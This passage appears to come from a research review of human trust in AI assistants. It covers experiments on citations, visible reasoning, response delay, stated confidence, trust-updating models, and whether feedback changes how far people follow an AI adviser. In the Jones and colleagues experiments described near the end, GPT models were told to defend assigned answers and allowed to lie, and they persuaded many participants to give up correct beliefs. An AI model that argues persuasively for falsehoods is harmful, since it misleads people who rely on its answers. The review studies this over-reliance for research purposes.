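Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also tested whether explanations and links to sources affect which answers people accept. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions. For each question, they saw a right or wrong answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
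|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. The study used questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw the answer alone accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

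Participants still over-relied on answers that came with sources, accepting more than two-thirds of the wrong ones. They clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. Kim and colleagues used links to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. In one of the three, the answer to whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil was "yes", but the figures given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants were less likely to accept the contradictory explanations. Contradiction was therefore a valid sign of error here, but it could expose only a minority of the wrong answers, and only to people who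 read closely enough to notice.

Links can also raise trust even when they are useless. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations came from searches on other people's questions.

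Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking.

Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or become suspicious after seeing an irrelevant address. The researchers didn't vary whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether citations helped people judge accuracy.

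The two experiments suggest that citations raise trust in an answer whether it is right or wrong, because they make it look well supported. The cited pages can reveal an error, but only to users who look at them. How much citations improve resolution therefore depends on how many users check them and whether the linked pages address the claim. Oumi found that more than half of Google's correct AI answers linked to pages that did not fully support them.

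### Visible reasoning

Many assistants now write out long reasoning before they answer, and some show users this reasoning or a summary of it. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but researchers dispute how faithfully it reflects the model's computation.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps people judge answers when they can follow a solution but couldn't produce one. The study gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, half of which DeepSeek's R1 model had answered correctly. Participants judged whether each of R1's answers was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

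One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers are derived from Palod and colleagues' published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
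| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results for full reasoning are better than this conclusion suggests, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Participants who saw the full reasoning judged correctly 60.4% of the time, the same as those who saw arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only answers.

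With only 25 people per group, differences of ten points could easily arise by chance, so the experiment can't establish which format is best. The case for showing arguments against an answer is plausible, because they give users reasons to doubt it that a one-sided explanation leaves out, but it needs a larger test.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) provides stronger evidence that seeing an AI's reasoning can make people defer to it more even when they have grounds to overrule it. In one phase, participants knew a relevant fact, and the researchers had told them that the AI didn't know it. Their final decisions agreed with the AI's 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

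In this study, longer reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning, whereas longer explanations were more persuasive in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and measures. People may want to see some reasoning before accepting a decision but not need much of it.

### Waiting for an answer and watching it appear

Delay may be another cue, since people may take it as a sign that the assistant is thinking. In interviews for *Watching AI Think* (2026), users of chatbots that displayed their thinking described the wait as effort, and those using a chatbot designed to seem expert described more trust in its suggestions.

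In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend, and its responses began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the responses as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Trust in the information did not differ detectably between the groups. Since the tasks had no right answers, the experiment doesn't show whether delay affects how people judge accuracy.

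*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that response delays reduced users' trust. Most participants said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest.

Data from a public website suggest that watching an answer appear matters more than waiting for it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed votes on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes reused a model's earlier answer to the same question. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while reused ones appeared almost at once.

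In the study, 265 texts received votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. Excluding ties, the same texts won 57% of their votes in the first case and 29% in the second. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to label a text incorrect when it appeared all at once. A comparison based on the site's random choice between new and reused answers showed a penalty of similar size.

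Identical texts are equally accurate, so how they appear doesn't indicate accuracy. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage. People may give credit for work they can watch, or they may find text easier to read when it arrives at a steady pace, which would be another fluency effect. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Votes measure which answer people preferred, not whether they would have acted on it.

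### When stated confidence is a good guide

People seem right to trust a well-calibrated assistant's confident answers more, but only if its confidence is also higher on right answers than on wrong ones and its wording conveys the difference.

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. Assistant A gives 75% confidence for every answer. Assistant B gives 95% confidence for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% for the other 40, of which 18 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user of B who checks only the 40 low-confidence answers will catch 22 of the 25 errors.

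B's confidence has an AUC of 0.82 (counting ties as half), slightly better than researchers have typically measured. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. That figure comes from 2024 work by Farquhar and colleagues, who had models answer the same question repeatedly and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. The 2026 paper also illustrates the limits of a well-calibrated signal. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right ones.

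These figures describe signals that researchers extract from models. Models' stated confidence has been less reliable. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that models were often overconfident when asked how sure they were, especially on specialised subjects. Newer models may do better, but greater accuracy alone wouldn't fix the problem, because users can't use an assistant's confidence to identify its wrong answers if it sounds equally sure of every answer, even if it is right 95% of the time.

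Confidence can therefore be a useful cue, as the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests, and users would be wrong to ignore all expressions of doubt. How useful it is depends on the assistant, and users can't tell from a single answer.

Users also have to understand the wording as the developer intended. In the trivia task from *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's". A developer could easily treat these phrases as equivalent. Percentages are more precise, but Kim and colleagues (2024) noted that even experts often misinterpret numerical statements of uncertainty.

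## How trust changes after each right or wrong answer

Tone, fluency and stated confidence give users only indirect evidence about an assistant. When users find out whether its answers were right, they can judge it by its track record instead. Each new outcome can then raise or lower their trust. Psychologists first tracked these changes in simulated factories, where operators could run a process by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

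### Operators and automatic controllers

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two such experiments. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. They took over from the automation when they distrusted it. When they trusted it, they used it, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. The most trusting operators therefore had the fewest chances to notice that they trusted it too much.

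John Lee, later co-author of the Lee and See review, worked with Moray on similar experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant. In their model, an operator's trust depended on their trust a moment earlier, how well the task was going and whether the automation had just failed. A fault could therefore affect trust for some time afterwards. The thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes four experiments in which operators also rated their confidence in running the plant by hand. Someone with little trust in the automation may still use it if they trust themselves even less.

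Operators respond to human partners in much the same way. In the simulations for *The dynamics of trust*, people handed over more work when they trusted their partner more, but the link was weaker for human partners than for automation.

Not all of the early findings have held up. According to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, another team repeated Muir and Moray's pasteuriser task in 2021 and got inconsistent results, mainly about which perceived quality of the automation best predicts trust. It was dependability in the newer study and faith in the system in the original. This doesn't cast much doubt on the finding that faults lower trust, but it is a reason to be cautious about the finer details.

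### Trust as two running counts

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple model of how trust changes. They developed it for robots, but it applies equally well to an assistant's answers. A person has one count for good experiences and another for bad ones, and each outcome adds to one of them:

after a right answer: new α = old α + s

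after a wrong answer: new β = old β + f

expected trust = α ÷ (α + β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α (alpha) | Running count in the assistant's favour |
| β (beta) | Running count against it |
| s | Weight the person gives to a success |
| f | Weight the person gives to a failure |
| r | The assistant's real accuracy, from 0 to 1 |

The model describes trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a proportion. Expected trust is the average of that distribution and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The counts don't start at zero, because people have some trust before the first answer. For calibration, it helps to read expected trust as the percentage of answers the person expects to be right.

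Illustration 1 shows how slowly trust can correct. A user starts with counts of 8 successes and 2 failures, so expected trust is 80%. The assistant is right only half the time, and the user checks every answer and adds 1 to the matching count. After 10 answers, five of them right, the counts are 13 and 7 and expected trust is 65%. It falls to 60% after 20 answers and reaches 55% only after 50, when the counts are 33 and 27.

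The user's trust changes slowly because counts of 8 and 2 carry as much weight as ten earlier answers. Someone who started with counts of 0.8 and 0.2 would also expect 80% of answers to be right, but would typically be near 55% after about five answers. That person would also overreact to chance, since a wrong first answer would cut their trust to 40%, compared with 73% for the first user. How quickly someone should adjust their trust depends on how good their reasons for the initial trust were.

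Illustration 2: lasting under-trust. Now suppose a failure counts double, so that s is 1 and f is 2. After enough answers, the starting counts hardly matter, and expected trust settles near:

(r × s) ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the user's trust is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. Even after learning whether each answer was right, the user trusts the assistant 8 percentage points too little, and more feedback of the same kind would not help.

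| Assistant's real accuracy | Settled trust if failures count double | Under-trust |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 70% | 54% | 16 points |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 99% | 98% | 1 point |

The same bias does much less harm when the assistant is nearly always right. In this model, the ratio of f to s determines the level at which trust settles, and the size of the weights relative to the starting counts determines how fast it gets there.

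### Whether failures count for more than successes

People often say that trust is easier to lose than to gain. This would be true even of a user who weighed every outcome equally. After 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, another right answer raises expected trust from 80% to 82%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 73%. The fall is four times as large as the rise because the user expected a right answer and learns more from a wrong one. A sharp drop after an error therefore doesn't prove bias. To find bias, researchers have to estimate how much weight the user gives to right and wrong answers.

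Guo and Yang fitted a model of trust, with separate weights for the automation's successes and failures, to data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' automatic threat detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. For most of them, the best-fitting weight was higher for failures than for successes.

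Participants may not have been wrong to count failures more heavily. Trust ratings can reflect how much an error matters as well as how likely it is, and missing a threat is more serious than most mistakes. The 82% in the second illustration is under-trust only if the user means it as an estimate of accuracy.

The model predicted participants' trust ratings with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. However, it relied on each person's first ten ratings and a new rating after every tenth trial. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

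Some people didn't fit the model at all. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed performance and then settled; "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging; and four "disbelievers", who reported very low trust almost throughout. The Bayesian decision makers were not necessarily well calibrated.

### How far people move after each answer

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured more directly how fast people learn. They told 240 American adults the correct answer after every trial and then asked how likely the AI was to be right on the next one.

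The benchmark was the two-count model with equal weights. The researchers estimated each person's starting counts by asking beforehand what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. A person who expects one answer to change their belief a lot has low starting counts.

Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark predicted (0.52 of the step). If halving both weights represents this fairly, the user in the first illustration would need 100 checked answers instead of 50 to reach 55%.

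The true shortfall may be smaller. People find hypothetical questions hard, and many of their answers made no sense, so Biswas and colleagues could use only about half of the recorded changes in belief in their strictest analysis. Random error in the remaining answers would also make participants look slower than they were. Looser rules for excluding answers gave similar results (0.47 to 0.49), but they don't remove the effect of random error.

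Someone might adjust their trust too little after every answer and still give each error twice the weight of a success. Their trust would then settle slowly and at too low a level.

People's first estimates also varied, and were about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. This general trust may therefore affect first expectations even if, as in the symptom experiment, it barely predicts who follows the advice.

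### Early errors and late errors

In the two-count model, trust depends only on how many answers were right and how many were wrong, so twenty right answers followed by twenty wrong ones leave a user with the same trust as the reverse order. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether order affects people's trust.

Participants saw 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label supposedly produced by an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the right labels first, while others started with all the wrong ones. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it. Everyone rated their trust after every five photographs and estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end.

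Order made a large difference to the people who knew about insects. Those who saw the errors first trusted the classifier less on average. This alone proves little, because the classifier's record looked worse to them for more of the session. But they also gave lower final estimates of its accuracy, which is better evidence because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels.

The participants' comments suggest why. Of the 27 experienced participants who saw the errors first, only eight said their trust had risen later, and 11 said they had never trusted the classifier. One participant noticed that it had improved but had already given up on it because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". In the other group, 21 of 28 said their trust had started high and then fallen.

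The novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy in either order. They had to judge the labels for themselves and could not recognise many of the errors, so they probably left most of the errors out of their estimates.

Users of current assistants are unlikely to see anything close to 21 errors in a row. What the participants should have concluded is also unclear. If the classifier's ability was constant, its accuracy was 47.5% in both orders. If its ability changed partway through, recent answers were the better guide, and participants who saw the errors first should have ended up trusting it more. Guo and Yang's model assumes constant ability, so it too would adjust slowly after a company replaced the AI model behind an assistant.

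Other research has found the opposite bias. Biswas and colleagues cite experiments in which people judging a sequence of evidence gave the most weight to the latest item. First impressions may outweigh later evidence only when they are bad enough to make people stop paying attention. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, even people who had given up on the classifier had to keep viewing its good answers, whereas at home they could have stopped using it.

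### Recovery after an error

Trust can recover quickly from a single harmless failure. In the first driving-simulator experiment by Kraus and colleagues, a malfunction made the car signal, slow down and stop at the side of the road. Average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then returned to 5.74 after the next successful overtaking manoeuvre. By the last manoeuvre, drivers who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much (5.99) as those who had not (5.72). Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest lasting effect.

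A cluster of confident errors does more lasting damage to trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people use a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. They then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers.

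The system was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal questions. They also judged the answers less accurately, making 78% of their decisions correctly, compared with 89% in the other group.

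Another experiment varied the number of confident errors. The table shows average bets in the two periods after the errors and total winnings from the 19th question on.

| Confident errors | Bet up to question 40 | Bet after question 40 | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
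| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

One confident error had no detectable effect, which fits the quick recovery in the driving simulator. After five confident errors, bets stayed low for the rest of the session, and more errors didn't lower them further. This caution cost participants money, because the confidence figures were reliable again.

The two-count model predicts that the trust gap between people who saw the five errors and the comparison group would shrink. With starting counts of 8 and 2 and equal weights, the gap would fall from 14 points just after the errors to 5 points by question 60. If failures count double, it would fall from 17 points to 6. In the experiment, the gap in bets did not shrink (it was 1.2 cents, then 1.5).

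This is probably because participants had lost trust in the confidence figure more than in the system's accuracy. They were betting on their own decisions, so anyone sure that an answer was wrong could have bet 10 cents on that. Before the five errors, high confidence had always meant a right answer. Afterwards, participants could no longer be sure of that, and a single count of right and wrong answers doesn't capture this change.

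Unnecessary doubt harmed trust less than confident errors did. When the five unusual answers were right but had confidence of only 10% to 40%, bets fell much less. But participants then won only 4.2 cents per question, almost as little as those who had seen confident errors (4.0) and less than those who had seen only normal questions (5.2). A company that monitored only loss of trust might not notice how much an underconfident assistant harms its users.

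"Slow recovery" here means slow over 45 questions, in an experiment that took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that strong mistrust might fade during the longer gaps between real uses.

### Carrying trust from one task to another

An assistant that makes a mistake in arithmetic may still be good at history. Whether users should trust it less on history depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated, which users usually don't know.

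Muir and Moray found that when one function of an automatic component failed, operators trusted the component's other functions less, but did not lose trust in a separate component in the same plant. A chat window looks like a single component, so an error on one subject will probably affect trust on others.

Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and limited the confident errors to one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. The loss of trust therefore spread to the other subject, where it was more than half as large, although participants could see which type each question was.

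Biswas and colleagues studied the same problem with larger differences in the AI's ability. Their participants did ten trials each of grammar checking (where the AI was right on 30% of trials), travel planning (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%), in varying order. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer.

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's performance in one task seems to have changed what people expected in another, although some of the link could come from people who give high ratings to everything. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, and the AI's real accuracy in the previous task predicted people's first estimate in the next one, but only when the analysis did not include their previous belief.

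Participants' estimates were 7 to 9 points higher when they moved to travel planning or picture questions than when they moved to grammar, even before they had seen any results. This difference was in the right direction but far too small, since the real differences were 30 and 60 points. The grammar task was an odd test of trust because participants only had to say whether a sentence was correct. An AI that is right 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question does worse than chance, so its users would do better to choose the opposite answer.

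Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer. Among people with the same belief, those who were more confident in themselves used it less. Lee studied this comparison between trust and self-confidence in the pasteurisation plant. Mistaken beliefs carried from one task to another can therefore change whether people rely on the AI or themselves, as well as what they say about the AI.

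### Errors on easy tasks

What people infer from an assistant's failure might depend on how hard the task was. If it fails only on hard tasks, they may assume that it is like a person and safe to use for easy ones, but if it fails on an easy task, they may wonder what else it gets wrong. AI systems fail on both hard and easy tasks, and researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a jagged frontier.

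In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

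Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and hard ones (25 cents) did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more. Earlier studies they cite found that people judge a system as less accurate when it fails on easy tasks. In a survey after the bidding, participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams also expected slightly less from AI than those who had seen errors on hard ones. It is therefore still unclear whether errors on easy tasks reduce trust more.

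A bid of 27 cents for a chance at 50 cents implies an expected success rate of 54%, if the bidder neither likes nor dislikes risk. By this measure, expected success fell from 54% to 42% as the success rate people had seen fell from 90% to 50%. This looks like the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found, but there are other explanations. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so, and many people dislike gambling. The averages also combine bids on easy and hard diagrams, so they don't show whether people learned which diagrams the tool was likely to get wrong.

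### Why one level of trust is not enough

Users can lose accuracy by trusting an AI equally on every task. Across the three tasks used by Biswas and colleagues, the AI's average accuracy is 60%. Suppose someone asks equally many questions of each kind and can answer 70% of each correctly without help. If they know only the AI's average accuracy, they will conclude that it is worse than they are, never use it, and get 70% right. Using it for everything would give 60%. If they know its accuracy on each task, they will use it only for picture questions and get 77% right.

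Keeping a separate estimate for each task means that each estimate rests on fewer answers. If a user needs 50 checked answers to correct one estimate, correcting three takes 150. Some carry-over between tasks is therefore reasonable. A sensible compromise is to use overall experience to set the starting counts for a new task, but keep those counts low so that results on the task itself come to outweigh them. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark, which is right for their experiment because the researchers chose the accuracy levels. But participants didn't know that, and a real assistant that does well on one kind of task often does well on others.

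Users also have to work out which tasks need separate estimates of an assistant's reliability, as common and obscure questions on the same subject may. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can comfortably rely on a tool with very unhuman abilities if its limits are clear. Their example is the calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. An assistant replies to almost any question, so users have to learn its limits from its mistakes.

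## What happens when users do not learn whether the answer was right

Users can learn an assistant's limits from its mistakes only if they discover those mistakes. Outside the laboratory, they often don't. Someone who follows diet advice may wait months to see a result. Someone whose job application fails can't tell whether the assistant's advice was at fault, and a question about a friend's motives may never be settled.

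Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared people who learned the right answers with people who didn't. They preregistered all four experiments, filing their predictions and planned analyses before analysing any data.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, one asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Students in the first two experiments got only 49% right, about the same as guessing.

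Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor" and answered them again. The instructions warned that the advisor might be wrong but didn't say that it was an AI. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each conversation, the researchers gave the model an answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Conversations could last up to five minutes, but in the first experiment they averaged 1.2 minutes and about six messages.

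In the first four conversations, which established its track record, the adviser defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. These conversations were about answers the participant felt very sure of, two right and two wrong. In every group, the adviser agreed with the participant on two of the four. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed. The main measure of persuasion was the share of participants who then switched to its answer.

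Some people would change an uncertain answer even without a persuasive adviser, so Jones and colleagues compared persuasion with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

Here c is the participant's confidence before the conversation, from 0 to 1. Someone completely unsure would switch half the time, and someone certain would never switch. The formula is an assumption, because no group reconsidered its answers without an adviser.

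### Persuasion with and without feedback

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one on which the participant had little confidence (21% and 23% on average). Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and half of them had conversations like those in the first two experiments. This time, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

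| Share persuaded in the fifth conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 39% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, sure | 67% | – | 21% | 3% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, sure | 38% | – | 48% | 3% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The bad adviser's lead in Experiment 3 (48% against 38%) could easily be due to chance. The samples were too small to rule out that a good record raised persuasion by ten points or so, but that would be much less than the 34- and 46-point gaps between good and bad advisers when people got feedback.

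Feedback did not protect people from a good adviser's mistake. In Experiment 3, two-thirds of those who had seen the adviser proved right four times then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned how reliable the adviser was on average, but that didn't help them judge whether a particular answer was right.

Jones and colleagues describe calibration in Experiment 1 as far from perfect because 61% still followed an adviser that had always been wrong. This is partly understandable, because these participants could do little better than guess on the fifth question, and in the two-count model a user with starting counts of 8 right and 2 wrong would still expect 57% of answers to be right after four failures. When participants were sure of their own answer, the same record cut persuasion to 21%, which was not significantly above the baseline.

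### Noticing an error without doubting the adviser

Participants without feedback had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when it defended the right answer and 54% when it defended the wrong one.

That ability depended on how confident participants were. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a true answer was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one for someone with 50% confidence, but 17 points more persuasive for someone with 90% confidence. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were right to begin with, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the adviser, but those who enjoyed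 effortful thinking were somewhat better.

Students who had resisted false claims in the early conversations still followed the adviser as readily in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. In Experiment 2, participants rated the always-right adviser as having been wrong less often (3.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for each of the others), but noticing this difference didn't change what they did.

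### Bare hints and human advisers

The other half of the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and instead saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. These hints persuaded 17% of people in the fifth round, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, a good record raised the figure for hints from 6% to 25%. Without feedback, the record again made no detectable difference (19% after a good record and 16% after a bad one).

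Jones and colleagues interpret this as learning about cue validity, in which people need only a record of how often the adviser's recommendations were right, not rapport with it. A good record had a fairly similar effect on the odds of persuasion in both settings, multiplying them by roughly eight in conversation and five with hints. But its effect on how far participants' confidence moved was about twice as large in conversation (37 points against 18, p = 0.049), so conversation may strengthen the effect of a good record.

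Experiment 4 used American adults recruited online instead of students. The adviser was either one of these adults or OpenAI's GPT-5, and the 263 decision-makers were not told which. All of them received feedback, and their adviser was right either every time or half the time.

| Share persuaded in the fifth conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
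| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Over all five conversations, 83% of participants advised by GPT-5 ended up with its answer, compared with 65% of those advised by a human. A perfect record also made a human adviser almost no more persuasive. This may be because people expect machines to be more consistent than humans, and so see a machine's past performance as a better guide. But 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as those who guessed correctly.

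The quality of the explanations is a more likely reason. Human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the answer, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the right answer. GPT-5 did so in 5%. One person argued for the right answer to the balloon question by saying that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Anyone who got feedback would have learned that this adviser was right, but would have had reason to think, from the argument, that it was luck. A human expert might have gained as much from a good record as GPT-5 did, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI.

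### Whether trust starts high and only falls

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". They had expected people to distrust the adviser at first and defer to it once it had proved reliable. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, but this preregistered comparison was not statistically significant. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) also found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

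However, much of what looks like high initial trust comes from what the model said. A participant who switches answers after hearing an argument may have trusted the argument more than the adviser. In Experiment 3, only about 30% of participants who disagreed with their first hint accepted it, although the screen attributed it to an AI assistant. Conversations persuaded roughly twice as many or more at the same stage.

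The second half is doubtful because the preregistered comparison was biased against finding that trust grows, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The adviser defended the right answer, which is easier, in 80% of the first conversations they counted but in only about half of the fifth conversations. They therefore ran an exploratory comparison with only the half-right group's first conversations as the baseline. Persuasion rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record (p = 0.041). When they used all first conversations as the baseline and adjusted for whether the adviser was right, the increase was no longer significant (p = 0.098). For human advisers, persuasion barely changed, from 50% to 51%.

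This is thin evidence of growing trust, since the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the problem. Experiment 3 provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Among people whose adviser had always been right, 67% of those who received feedback accepted its final answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of about 50. Feedback confirming a good record raised acceptance by 29 points, about as much as feedback confirming a bad record lowered it (27 points).

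These participants also learned from feedback that two of the four answers they had felt surest of were wrong, which may have made them more willing to defer to the adviser. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants with the bad adviser received the same feedback about their own answers and deferred less. In Experiments 1 and 2, persuasion was already around 90% without feedback, so a good record could raise it only slightly. Trust in a capable assistant probably can grow, but the growth will tend to go undetected in experiments where trust starts near the maximum.

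### Mistakes, lies and flattery

After the fifth conversation, participants rated the adviser on seven-point scales. These are the averages from Experiment 1, in which everyone had feedback.

| Rating | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How likely they would be to follow it in real life | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
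| How likely it was to have made errors | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| How likely it was to be under instructions to mislead | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

Participants had a good sense of how often the adviser had been wrong. But they were nearly as willing to follow the adviser that was right half the time as the one that was always right, even though half-right advice on two-option questions is no better than a coin toss.

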